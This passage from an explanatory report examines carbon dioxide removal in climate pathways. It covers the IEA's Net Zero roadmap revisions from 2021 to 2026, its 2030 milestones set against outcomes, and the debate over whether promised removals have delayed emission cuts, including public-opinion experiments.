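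Some recent evidence supports them. Biochar output almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, because producers can build small plants near a supply of waste wood or straw and need no pipeline. Of the demonstration projects that planned to start removing carbon in 2025, 59% were operating or under construction by early 2026. That is a much better record than earlier CCS projects had, though many of these projects are small and some may still fail. Governments could also make polluters pay for removal, as they once made power stations install scrubbers.

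The historical comparison has a weakness, however, because researchers can measure long-term growth only for technologies that spread. It therefore shows how fast successful technologies can grow, but not how often technologies succeed. Kazlou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting failed projects as well. Carbon removal also differs from solar panels and phones, which are mass-produced and bought by people who want to use them. It has few customers. Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the credits from new removal methods, and it recently changed the pace of its purchases.

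Solar power and phones are better comparisons for biochar and small direct air capture units than for BECCS power stations with pipelines. Some methods could therefore grow by 35% a year for 25 years, but nothing in the record so far makes that likely for all of them together.

### What the 2026 scenarios treat as achievable

For the 2026 report, eight modelling teams ran three scenarios under common instructions. In Targets & Pledges, countries do what they have promised, without the United States. In Highest Ambition, all countries cut emissions as fast as the modellers consider feasible. Delayed Ambition follows the pledges until 2035 and then speeds up. The middle values for removal are:

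| Gt of carbon dioxide a year | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets & Pledges | 2.4 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| Highest Ambition | 2.9 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| Delayed Ambition | 2.5 | 7.0 | 23.6 |

The teams had to consider food supply and the protection of ecosystems, and Gidden and colleagues checked whether CCS grew at a believable speed. One Highest Ambition run failed that check, and the organisers explained why they left it out of their comparison of methods. Readers of the IPCC's 2018 collection learned less about most failed runs.

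In Highest Ambition, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around 2050. Emissions cuts account for 84% of the fall to net zero carbon dioxide, and removal accounts for the other 16%. But the amount removed by new methods in 2050 ranges from 0.9 to 6.4 Gt a year across the models. Reaching the low end would require growth of about 28% a year from 2025, which is much more plausible than the 38% needed for the high end.

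Highest Ambition assumes that every country takes part, and the scenario team writes that removal in the scenarios often grows at rates "rarely observed historically". The report's summary is less cautious, although it rests on the same scenarios. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) found that government pledges add up to 3.6 Gt of removal a year by 2050, mostly from forests and soils. That is 5.2 Gt short of Highest Ambition.

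The delay in Delayed Ambition raises peak warming by about 0.15°C and means the world has to remove over 150 Gt more by 2100. Because land for forests runs short, almost all the extra removal comes from the new methods, which reach nearly 17 Gt a year by 2100, over 8,000 times what they removed in 2025.

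## The IEA's Net Zero roadmap and its revisions from 2021 to 2026

The IEA's *Net Zero by 2050* roadmap, published in May 2021, is the best-known 1.5°C scenario for the energy sector. The first version included fairly little carbon removal. Yearly revisions have kept the 2050 end date but moved the starting point. Enough time has passed to compare many of the roadmap's 2030 milestones with what has happened.

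### How the IEA built the 2021 roadmap

The NZE Scenario was the IEA's first detailed pathway to net zero, but the agency had worked back from climate goals before. According to the IEA, its first such scenario, in 2006, brought emissions back to their 2005 level by 2050, and one from 2008 halved them by the same year.

The modellers fixed net zero carbon dioxide in 2050 for energy and industrial processes together. They ruled out offsets from outside the energy sector, so an airline could not cancel its emissions by paying for a forest. Total emissions also had to fit the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C without overshoot. Evans gives the figures for 2020–2050:

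450 Gt (energy and industry) + 45 Gt (land use) = 495 Gt

The budget was 500 Gt, which left a margin equal to about six weeks of emissions at the 2026 rate. The plan also depended on steep cuts in methane and other gases.

The IEA derived more than 400 milestones from these conditions. Its May 2021 press release, *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*, lists the most prominent. From 2021, companies would invest in no new fossil-fuel supply projects and approve no new coal plants without carbon capture. Carmakers would sell no new petrol or diesel cars from 2035, and the world's electricity would reach net zero emissions in 2040.

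In this version, BECCS and direct air capture remove 1.9 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2050. The 18 pathways in the IPCC's 2018 collection that also reach net zero energy emissions by 2050 remove between 3.5 and 16 Gt that year. The roadmap also uses about half as much carbon capture and half as much bioenergy as those pathways typically do. Its bioenergy use, 100 exajoules, is at the low end of the range where biomass use may stop being sustainable.

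With less BECCS, the IEA had to assume more hydrogen, wind and solar power. Hydrogen and hydrogen-based fuels supply 33 exajoules in 2050, compared with a typical 18 in the IPCC pathways, and wind and solar supply about 70% of electricity, compared with 50%. A government that doubted BECCS could prefer this plan, but it would then have to count on large growth in a hydrogen industry that barely existed.

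The IEA openly stated that most of the emissions cuts up to 2030 come from technologies already on sale in 2021, but almost half of the cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were then only at the prototype or demonstration stage. It named advanced batteries, electrolysers (which make hydrogen from water and electricity) and direct air capture with storage as the most important of these.

### Milestones and outcomes

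The table sets the 2021 roadmap's milestones for 2030 beside later statistics from the IEA and industry bodies:

| | Milestone for 2030 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power added per year | 630 GW | 450–600 GW (2024) |
| Wind power added per year | 390 GW | about 117 GW (2024) |
| Electric share of new car sales | over 60% | about 25% (2025) |
| Low-emissions hydrogen per year | 150 million tonnes | under 1 million tonnes (2024) |
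| Carbon dioxide captured by CCS per year | 1.6 Gt | about 0.05 Gt (early 2025) |
| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | 4% | about 1.8% (2025) |
| Coal supply compared with 2020 | −52% | +14% (2024) |

Solar is given as a range because some statisticians add up the rated power of the panels, while others count the smaller amount that the grid connection can carry. By the higher count, the world had almost reached the 2030 milestone six years early.

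Electric cars' share of sales has also grown quickly, about fivefold in five years from less than 5% in 2020. To meet the roadmap's 2030 milestone, it would have to rise by another 35 percentage points in the next five years. In 2025 the IEA expected it to reach just over 40% in 2030 under stated policies.

Hydrogen and CCS are far behind. The CCS milestone required growth from about 0.04 Gt to 1.6 Gt in ten years:

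(1.6 ÷ 0.04)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 45% a year

Nuclear power grew 28% a year at a similar stage. Hydrogen has a similar problem to CCS. A steelworks or shipping company usually pays more for low-emissions hydrogen than for the fuel it replaces, so few developers have found buyers willing to sign long-term contracts.

Some mature technologies also missed their milestones. Wind turbines were mature in 2021, but yearly additions in 2024 were less than a third of the milestone. Efficiency also fell short, although it depends largely on insulation, better motors and heat pumps, all of which were already on sale. In 2025, the world economy grew by 3.1% and energy supply by 1.3%, according to ETC's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly tracker from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and research groups. Each unit of output therefore took roughly 1.8% less energy, which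 is less than half the pace of improvement the roadmap needed.

The result for coal is the hardest to reconcile with the roadmap. In the 2021 version, as Evans reported, renewable energy overtakes coal by 2026 and passes oil and gas before 2030. In 2024, according to ETC's data, coal supplied about 50,000 terawatt-hours of energy and renewables 23,000. Coal's rise since 2020 is partly recovery from the pandemic, but supply in 2024 was also about 11% above its 2019 level. Renewables met 99% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. That stops most of the growth in fossil-fuel power, but the roadmap required renewables to cover all the growth and also replace existing coal plants. Solar power can therefore exceed its milestone while emissions remain far above the pathway.

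### How the IEA underestimated solar power

For more than a decade, the IEA's main projections erred in the other direction on solar, underestimating its growth. In its 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, the agency projected 244 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, and by 2024 it was installing roughly twice as much in a single year. *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from the Canadian policy institute IISD, notes that wind and solar have historically grown faster than projected in successive versions of the Stated Policies Scenario.

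One reason is that the scenario includes only policies that governments have adopted or worked out in detail. Its earlier projections therefore turned out too low when China and others later strengthened their support for solar. The IEA can fairly say that it never called these projections forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts because they had nothing better.

The other reason is that solar panels become cheaper as factories make more of them. Evans reports the IEA's estimate that solar costs have fallen by 90% since 2010. Over roughly the same period, installed capacity grew from about 40 GW to 2,200 GW, which is 5.8 doublings:

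0.1^(1/5.8) ≈ 0.67

Costs therefore fell by about a third each time capacity doubled. A modeller who assumes too few new panels also gets a price that is too high, which then seems to justify the low number of panels, so both errors grow with time.

Even the IEA's original 2021 roadmap was too cautious about solar. The first full update, *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023), raised the 2030 figure for yearly solar additions from 630 to 820 GW, but cut the figures for low-emissions hydrogen from 150 to 70 million tonnes and for CCS from 1.6 to about 1 Gt.

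This record makes it hard to apply one discount to all ambitious scenarios, because the errors vary widely in size and go in both directions. Halving every growth assumption in the 2021 roadmap would still have greatly overestimated hydrogen, and it would have underestimated solar. Judging each technology separately, as Kazlou and colleagues did with CCS, works better.

### The same end date with a later start

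While the technologies diverged, emissions kept rising. The main revisions look like this:

| Edition | Carbon dioxide from energy | Warming, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 Gt in 2020, 21 Gt in 2030, zero in 2050 | no overshoot of 1.5°C |
| 2023 | 37 Gt in 2022, 24 Gt in 2030, zero in 2050 | peak just under 1.6°C around 2040 |
| 2025 | 38 Gt in 2024, 18 Gt in 2035, zero in 2050 | peak about 1.65°C around 2050 |
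| 2026 | zero in 2050 | just below 1.7°C in 2050 |

In the last two editions, warming falls back below 1.5°C by 2100. The 2025 figures come from the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, which says that exceeding 1.5°C "is now inevitable". The difference between 1.65°C and "just below 1.7°C" may be mostly rounding, since Evans found that the main scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook 2026* had changed little in a year.

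Simple geometry explains most of the drift. Suppose emissions stay at a level E until year s and then fall in a straight line to zero in year T. Total emissions from 2020 are:

E × (s − 2020) + E × (T − s) ÷ 2

If the net-zero date T stays fixed, each year of delay adds half a year's emissions. At 38 Gt a year, that is 19 Gt, or almost 0.01°C of warming. To keep total emissions unchanged, T has to move one year earlier for every year of delay, so a five-year delay would require net zero in 2045 instead of 2050. The IEA kept 2050, so the extra emissions raised the scenario's temperature.

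The published figures allow a rough check. With straight lines between the points given for the 2025 version, emissions from 2024 to 2050 add up to:

11 × (38 + 18) ÷ 2 + 15 × 18 ÷ 2 ≈ 440 Gt

The 2021 version allowed 450 Gt from 2020. The later version allows almost the same amount but starts counting four years later. The energy sector emitted about 145 Gt in those four years, so the total allowed since 2020 rose by about 140 Gt, which adds 0.06°C of warming.

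The budget also turned out to be smaller than first estimated. It was 500 Gt from the start of 2020, and the world emitted about 250 Gt by the end of 2025, which should have left 250 Gt. Forster and colleagues now estimate that 130 Gt remained. The 120 Gt difference adds another 0.05°C. Together, the two effects raise the peak from 1.5°C to about 1.62°C, close to the IEA's figure. Differences in methane and in the exact course of emissions could account for the remaining gap.

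The later versions are also harder to carry out, even though they allow more warming. Emissions fall by an average of 1.3 Gt a year in the first decade of the 2021 version, compared with 1.8 Gt a year until 2035 in the 2025 version. Despite the larger cuts, the IEA calls this a "slightly less rapid transition" because emissions in any given year are higher than in earlier versions.

RFF, an American research institute also known as Resources for the Future, gives a more dramatic number. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), subtitled *How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C*, calculates that emissions in the NZE Scenario fall by 13.4% a year until 2050. The largest drop this century was 5%, in the pandemic year 2020. However, a constant percentage cut never reaches zero, so this rate depends heavily on the small amount that RFF counts as remaining in 2050. Starting from 38 Gt, 13.4% a year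 for 26 years leaves 0.9 Gt. If the remainder were 0.5 Gt, the rate would be about 15%, though the world would look almost the same. The fall to 18 Gt by 2035 is a fairer measure:

1 − (18 ÷ 38)^(1/11) ≈ 6.6% a year

That still means a bigger cut than the pandemic caused, every year for eleven years, in a growing economy.

### How removals took over the last part of the route

In the 2021 version, carbon removals only had to offset emissions that were hard to eliminate. Once warming peaks above the target, they also have to cool the planet.

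The IEA warned of this danger in its 2023 update, which modelled a Delayed Action Case where clean energy grows too slowly until 2030. According to IEAGHG's *IEA Net Zero Roadmap Update* (2023), nearly 5 Gt of CO2 would then have to be removed from the air every year in the second half of the century, and the temperature could not return to 1.5°C if removal failed at that scale. Over 50 years this adds up to about 250 Gt, enough to lower the temperature by about 0.11°C. By 2025, the IEA's main scenario included a larger overshoot.

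The IEA said plainly that the NZE Scenario was "no longer a limited-overshoot scenario" and that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 was possible only with carbon removal technologies in the second half of the century. It added that the new trajectory lay well within the range of the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, including those with high overshoot. This is true but less reassuring than it seems, because that range includes pathways with more BECCS than the IPCC's own reviewers thought achievable.

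Much of the difference in warming between the NZE Scenario and the IEA's other scenarios now comes late in the century. In the 2026 edition, warming in 2050 is 2°C under current policies, 1.9°C under stated policies and just below 1.7°C in the NZE Scenario. Rapid emissions cuts account for that gap of 0.2 to 0.3°C and would also prevent much of the later warming in the other scenarios. But returning from almost 1.7°C to 1.5°C depends on carbon removal after 2050, which the people following the plan until then would leave to their successors.

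The IEA could instead have brought net zero forward to the early 2040s, which would have made the yearly cuts steeper still, or stated that the 1.5°C goal was lost and modelled the lowest achievable peak. Keeping 2050 lets countries and companies compare the scenario with their own net-zero dates. But a reader who looks only at the title, "Net Zero Emissions by 2050", would not notice that the scenario used to avoid an overshoot and now includes one that lasts for decades.

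### From a scenario to the COP28 goals

The roadmap's clearest political success came in December 2023 at COP28, the United Nations climate talks in Dubai. Governments agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable power capacity and doubling the yearly rate of efficiency gains by 2030. The IEA writes that the 2021 roadmap and its 2023 update "played a key role in formulating" these goals. The 2023 update had quantified both, at about 11,000 GW of renewable capacity and efficiency gains of 4% a year.

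The IEA had calculated what the world would need in 2030 if it were to reach net zero in 2050, and governments adopted two of those requirements as political goals. Building more solar farms is popular, but it does little for the climate if coal plants keep running, and governments were more hesitant about the matching steps for fossil fuels. The Dubai text calls for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" but does not rule out new oil and gas fields or set a date for ending coal power.

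In its 2025 and 2026 editions, the IEA used the goals as a standard and pointed out that the revised NZE Scenario still achieves them. Since the goals came from earlier versions of the same scenario, this confirms that the IEA has kept part of the plan, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will carry it out. The 2026 edition also includes a newer aim for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. According to Evans, governments failed to adopt it at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026.

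Progress towards the Dubai goals is mixed. In 2025 the IEA expected renewable capacity to grow about 2.6-fold from 2022 to 2030, which is short of tripling but closer than most people would have guessed in 2021. Efficiency gains have stayed well below 4% a year. The goals still seem useful because they are specific enough for anyone to check, and governments can report progress on them each year, which they can't do with a temperature target for 2100.

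### Too much new technology, or too little oil

Critics who wanted faster climate action welcomed the roadmap's finding on new oil and gas fields, but some distrusted the technologies it relied on. Almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050 depended on technologies not yet on the market, so a delay in a few of them would leave some emissions with nothing to offset them. By the IEA's calculation, this share fell to about 35% in the 2023 update. Part of the drop came from technical progress, since new kinds of battery had gone on sale. The update also replaced some hydrogen and CCS with more solar power and electric cars, which made the plan less dependent on unproven technologies.

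The criticism still applies to CCS. The reduced milestone of 1 Gt in 2030 is more than two and a half times the highest level that Kazlou and colleagues considered feasible. The IEA said carbon capture had a record of underperformance, but kept it in the plan because cement works and some other factories have few alternatives.

Oil producers criticized the IEA from the opposite side. In June 2021 Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Abdulaziz bin Salman, compared the roadmap to a sequel to the film *La La Land*. In 2023, after the IEA said fossil-fuel demand would soon peak, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, warned that such predictions could discourage investment and lead to "energy chaos".

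They argue that if investors stopped financing new fields before oil demand fell, supply would run short and prices would rise. In the 2021 scenario, demand falls by about three quarters by 2050, and existing fields can meet what is left. Holding production at its present level would require new fields, because output from existing ones declines every year, as the IEA stressed in a 2025 study.

This is a sound objection to cutting supply alone, but the roadmap did not propose that. Its statement about new fields depended on the fall in demand. Headlines in 2021 often left out that condition, and some campaigners cited the statement as if it settled whether individual drilling projects should go ahead. Goal-led scenarios are easy to misread this way because a milestone quoted on its own sounds like an instruction.

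### The American threat to leave

Under President Trump the United States turned this criticism into a dispute over the agency's future. It first demanded that the IEA change its scenarios. Until 2020 the agency had published a Current Policies Scenario, in which governments adopt no further measures. The agency then dropped the scenario, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a pathway prevailing. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels, argued that this decision led to "unrealistic projections", because the agency gave prominence to a scenario in which countries keep their climate pledges. The institute credits Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, with forcing the agency to change its scenarios by threatening to withhold American funding.

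The IEA revived the scenario in November 2025 and placed it first in that year's outlook. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics, called the revived version a "zombie scenario from the past" (Beer, 2025, *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*). Evans counted how often the outlook's text mentioned each scenario and found that the NZE Scenario was getting less and less attention.

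Some of its assumptions are hard to believe. Electric cars never exceed their present low share of sales in India or the United States, and countries let planned efficiency rules lapse. Even so, renewable energy nearly triples by 2050, while demand for oil grows by 11% and for gas by 31%. The scenario is useful as a lower bound on policy, but using it as a forecast could repeat the IEA's old mistake with solar power.

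The dispute continued after the revival. In Paris on 17 February 2026, Wright threatened to take the United States out of the IEA. *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency* (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026) reports that Wright accused the agency of behaving like a "climate advocacy organization" and said, "We don't need a net-zero scenario, that's ridiculous, that's never going to happen." Wright repeated the threat in New York in September but expressed a "strong preference" for reform over leaving, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

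The threat matters because the United States helps fund the IEA, though sources disagree on the American share of the budget. Evans puts it at 14%, the Institute for Energy Research at 18% and Offshore Engineer at around a quarter.

Wright's remark may well prove right as a prediction, since emissions would have to start falling almost at once, and faster than in 2020. But the NZE Scenario was never a prediction. A better objection would be that a scenario becomes less useful as its goal gets further out of reach, and that analysts' time is better spent on paths governments might take. The IEA can answer that without such a scenario nobody could say how far current policies fall short, or how much of the shortfall lies in power stations, cars or buildings.

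### How the IEA has defended the scenario

The IEA usually replies to both groups that the NZE Scenario is one possible path and that each country will find its own. This answers the charge that the agency is issuing orders, but it is a weaker answer to people who doubt the technologies, because other paths to 1.5°C now also need large carbon removals.

In the agency's 2025 version, energy investment rises from $3.3 trillion to about $4.8 trillion a year over the next decade. Households still pay about as much for energy until 2035 as they do now, and less after that, because lower fuel bills and better efficiency offset the extra investment. Import bills fall by about two thirds in countries that import fuel. These savings depend on the whole plan working, including the efficiency gains that have so far fallen short, so a partial attempt cannot be assumed to produce them.

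Events in 2026 strengthened the security part of the argument. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. Many countries now want electric cars and domestic power sources so that they can import less oil, whatever they think about the climate. In the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA found that carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. The agency also kept the NZE Scenario despite the American threat. In that scenario, emissions have to fall from near-record levels to zero in 24 years.

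## Whether promised removals delayed emission cuts

World emissions kept rising while modellers added more carbon removal to their pathways. Many critics think the removals are partly to blame, because a government that expects to take carbon out of the air later feels less pressure to stop emitting it now. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence or moral hazard, an insurance term for people taking more risks when somebody else will cover the loss. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms.

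The accusation is that modellers assumed removals, policymakers relied on them, and countries cut emissions less as a result. The pathways show that modellers assumed removals, but it is much harder to show that policymakers relied on them, or that countries would otherwise have cut emissions more.

### The argument of Anderson and Peters

The best-known version of the accusation is *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016), a two-page article published in *Science* ten months after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Its argument has four steps.

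They began with the assumptions in 76 scenarios, from five models, that were likely to keep warming below 2°C. The scenarios had a budget of 600 to 1,200 Gt of carbon dioxide from 2016. In many of them, the removals were about as large as the budget.

They also argued that climate policy relied on these models although few policymakers, or even academics, understood how much removal the models included. This was hard to see because modellers usually report net emissions. A pathway with net emissions of 5 Gt in 2070 looks the same on a graph whether it involves 5 Gt of emissions and no removal or 20 Gt of emissions and 15 Gt of removal.

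The third step in the argument was that the removals might never happen. Two decades of research had not made carbon capture viable even at coal plants, which burn a more uniform fuel than biomass plants do. The models also typically assumed that energy crops would cover one to two times the area of India. If governments relied on removals that then failed, they could not undo the emissions made in the meantime, and poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most.

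They concluded that governments should fund research into removal but plan their emissions cuts "on the premise that they will not work at scale". The reasoning is easiest to see as a comparison of four outcomes:

| | Removal works at scale | Removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cut fast and don't count on removal | Less warming than planned | Cuts alone meet the target |
| Governments cut slowly and count on removal | Small, temporary overshoot | High warming that nobody can reverse |

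Relying on carbon removal saves some money if it works but does lasting damage if it fails. Anderson and Peters therefore called it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", not an insurance policy.

They warned that the worst outcome would resemble the 4°C world that people feared before Paris. That seems too high if removal is the only thing that fails. P4, the BECCS-heavy pathway from the IPCC's 2018 report, removes 1,191 Gt by 2100. Without that removal, and with everything else going to plan, the extra warming would be:

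1,191 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54°C

Half a degree is a lot of warming, but it doesn't account for the difference between 1.5°C and 4°C. Warming would reach 4°C only if the expectation of removal had also made governments abandon most of their other emission cuts, and the article gave no evidence of that.

### The reply in *Science*

A few weeks later, 46 researchers objected in a letter, *The promise of negative emissions* (Lackner, Aines and colleagues, 2017), that Anderson and Peters had shown no link between faith in removal and slow emissions cuts. They offered free-riding as a simpler explanation. A country pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each country is tempted to let the others do the work. This would happen even if nobody had ever thought of BECCS.

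They also argued that removal might suffer less from free-riding, because it requires money but no change in how people live. This argument has held up poorly. Other countries still benefit when one country pays for removal, and few governments have paid for much of it. Microsoft has bought most of the credits from new removal methods.

Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site, reprinted the letter with the reply from Anderson and Peters, who insisted that there was evidence of delay. First, they said, scenarios without negative emissions include considerably less fossil fuel use than scenarios with them. Second, the "emissions gap", the distance between countries' pledges and what the Paris targets require, would be much larger if the calculation excluded removals.

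Both statements are correct, but they describe models and benchmarks. When a least-cost model allows for future carbon removal, its pathways include smaller emission cuts now, an effect that Emmerling and colleagues later measured in detail. This doesn't show that any government cut emissions less because it expected removals later.

Promised removals could delay emission cuts because a benchmark that allows for them makes a weak pledge look closer to adequate. UNEP's change of scenario in 2026 made pledges look better in this way. But countries' pledges fall far short even of the easier benchmark, so governments might have ignored a stricter one as well.

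### How a promise could weaken policy without bad faith

The critics can argue that promised removals delayed emission cuts without assuming that anyone intended the delay. In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015), Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher who had worked in the planning units of two ministries, wrote that climate advisers felt pressure to be pragmatic or be ignored. An adviser who declared 2°C out of reach would lose their audience, so many looked for ways to keep it possible.

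Geden cites a series of postponed deadlines. In 2007 the IPCC wrote that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next report included pathways to the same target in which emissions in 2030 were higher than in 2014. Those pathways then required emissions to fall by 6% a year, although advisers had once considered anything above 3% infeasible. A 6% annual cut halves emissions in 11 years, compared with 23 years at 3%. UNEP also moved the deadline in its yearly gap report from 2020 to 2030. Adding removals made these extensions possible, and politicians were "delighted to hear" that the target was still within reach.

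Geden doesn't document the pressure with interviews or internal papers, but anyone can check the deadlines. The IEA's revisions since 2021 follow a similar pattern, except that the agency now states openly that its scenario overshoots 1.5°C.

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) argues that the IPCC's authority then helped to make removal look normal. It reconstructs how RCP2.6 became an official pathway although its creators doubted that it was technically feasible. Some participants at the 2007 expert meeting, including Bill Hare, argued that leaving it out would be "policy prescriptive", since researchers would then stop studying that future. A committee set up to examine the pathway checked that its assumptions were logical and that other teams could reproduce the result, but did not have to judge whether any society would accept or build so much BECCS.

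Earlier IPCC scenarios had started from plausible social trends, such as faster industrialisation. The new ones started from the amount of heat trapped in 2100, which left more room for speculative technology. Once RCP2.6 existed, politicians could treat 2°C as feasible, and Beck and Mahony argue that this helped to produce the Paris Agreement. They call such pathways "performative", meaning that they help to bring about the future they describe. So far RCP2.6 has helped only to get the target adopted, since BECCS still hardly exists.

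McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, see BECCS as one episode in a longer history. They divide climate policy into five phases, each with a new way of stating the goal and new technologies that were supposed to make it affordable:

| Phase | How governments stated the goal | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests |
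| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts | Efficiency, switching from coal to gas, CCS |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million | CCS on fossil fuels, early BECCS |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | Carbon budgets | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | Temperature limits | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal |

In their account, each technology was first a way to make the target cheaper to meet, but as countries delayed other measures, the target could no longer be met without it. They expect modellers to turn next to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, because that could lower temperatures directly once the carbon budget has run out. They stress that scientists can make such promises in good faith and that the delay may be visible only in hindsight.

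Their most concrete example concerns ordinary CCS. Power companies could call a new fossil-fuel plant "CCS-ready", meaning that they could add capture equipment later, which made it easier to keep building such plants. This is better evidence of delay than a comparison of scenarios, because the promise of a technology affected an actual investment.

The rest of the history is less conclusive. Most of its national examples come from the United Kingdom, and a new promise that appears when policy is failing could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The history also leaves out promises that were fulfilled. Solar and wind power were expensive in the 1990s, for example, and governments that waited for prices to fall were eventually able to buy cheap solar panels.

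In 2021, the climate scientists Dyke, Watson and Knorr argued in *Climate scientists* that the goal of net zero greenhouse gas emissions had licensed a "burn now, pay later" approach. They admitted that its simplicity had deceived them too. Knorr recalled publishing a calculation after 2008 in which an "artificial sink" balanced the remaining emissions, without asking how large it would have to be or whether anyone could build it. The three struggled to think of a single climate scientist who had considered the Paris goals feasible in 2015, and wrote that their cowardice had left them having to keep quiet about the growing absurdity of the removals.

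This testimony supports Geden's description of the pressure on scientists, but it comes from three people looking back. It is also better evidence of why researchers stayed silent than of what governments would have done if researchers had spoken up.

Their article met an objection much like the one they had raised. Knorr's *Let us move on from 'net zero'* reports that many readers feared their article would undermine efforts to cut emissions. *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice* (Fulvi and Mintz-Woo, 2025) likewise argues that treating removal as a moral hazard does not help a fair transition, and considers the case for using removal strong despite some possible injustices.

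### What policymakers knew about the assumptions

Modellers can answer that they never promised anything, since a pathway only shows what would follow if its assumptions held. They also published those assumptions, and some researchers, such as Fuss and colleagues, warned against relying on BECCS too early. Beck and Mahony, who are critical of the pathways, agree that the assumptions behind RCP2.6 were "quite openly acknowledged". They write that modellers know their models' weaknesses and try to explain them, but the explanations often don't reach the people who use the results.

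The IPCC was responsible for part of that loss. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a leading IPCC scientist, later said that the pathways in its 2014 report had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". The 2018 summary was much clearer in its figures for BECCS and its warnings. A government that relied on removals before 2018 could plausibly say that it hadn't known, but that excuse has been weak since then.

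In Carbon Brief's *In-depth*, a survey of experts, Joeri Rogelj said that large-scale removal never seemed realistic unless governments penalised or strongly discouraged emissions. The models include such a penalty, a carbon price that rises steeply over the century. A government that counts on the removals but refuses to tax or restrict emissions has rejected the condition that makes them affordable, so it can't cite the modelled pathway to defend its policy.

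Anderson and Peters called reliance on removals a moral hazard, which requires people to know that they are insured, but they also wrote that policymakers mostly didn't know about the removals. The two claims can be reconciled if policymakers relied on removals unknowingly. A minister who adopts a 2030 target from a pathway with 600 Gt of BECCS relies on BECCS even if he has never heard of it. Better graphs and summaries would help that minister, but they wouldn't stop one who understands the assumption and welcomes the delay.

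Some governments have knowingly offered removals in place of cuts. Dyke and colleagues recall that, in the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, the United States wanted to subtract the carbon its forests absorbed from its obligation to burn less coal, oil and gas. It largely got its way, although the Senate never ratified the treaty. The proposal relied on existing forests and had nothing to do with BECCS or the models' later pathways.

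Today's plans are harder to interpret. Governments have pledged some removal by 2050, mostly from forests and soils, but countries and companies often set a single net-zero target without saying how much they will cut and how much they will remove. For example, a company that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year can reach net zero for that gas by cutting 9 million and removing 1 million, or by cutting 5 million and removing 5 million. Until it publishes separate figures, outsiders can't tell whether it plans to replace cuts with removals.

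If governments had seriously relied on the new removal methods, they would probably be paying for them, but the plants now operating or under construction fall far short of what the most ambitious scenarios need by 2030. Governments may like the promise of removals because it costs nothing now. But the shortfall would be the same if most of them had hardly thought about BECCS.

### Experiments with the public

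Researchers have tested a different version of the claim, that learning about carbon removal makes ordinary people less supportive of emissions cuts. If it does, voters could put less pressure on their governments.

In 2017 a team from the universities of Michigan and Chicago published an experiment with 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general or about one method, and all then answered questions about climate policy. EPIC, an energy policy institute in Chicago, summarised the result as a "yes": removal could pose a risk to emissions cuts. The details are less clear-cut. The researchers separated two effects:

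total effect = effect through perceived threat + direct effect

People who read about BECCS, direct air capture or removal in general saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. In some groups, reading about removal also directly increased support for cuts, which partly offset this. Reading about new forests did not reduce the perceived threat, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts.

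The same team ran two more experiments in *Moral hazard or not?* (2022), this time varying whether people also read about the damage from climate change. The effects were very small or absent, depending on the design, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022). Sol Hart, one of the researchers, concluded that people who talk to the public about removal "shouldn't be overly concerned".

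Surveys record what people say, which may differ from what they do. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, therefore measured behaviour. They ran advertisements for a large American environmental group on Facebook, in three experiments with about 340,000 users altogether. Two of the experiments included carbon removal. One counted how many users signed up for the group's newsletter, and the other how many "liked" its page:

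| Share of users who responded | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newsletter** | | | |
| Message about cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| "Don't be distracted" by removal | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal makes cuts unnecessary | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| **Likes** | | | |
| Message about cutting emissions | 2.70% | 2.55% | 3.32% |
| "Don't be distracted" by removal | 2.60% | 2.76% | 2.69% |
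| Removal makes cuts unnecessary | 2.13% | 2.22% | 2.43% |

Merk and Wagner interpret their experiments as showing little or no effect overall. That seems right for the likes, where most differences are small. But mentioning removal reduced newsletter sign-ups by 36 to 43% among liberals and by more than half among moderates, and these differences are too large to be due to chance.

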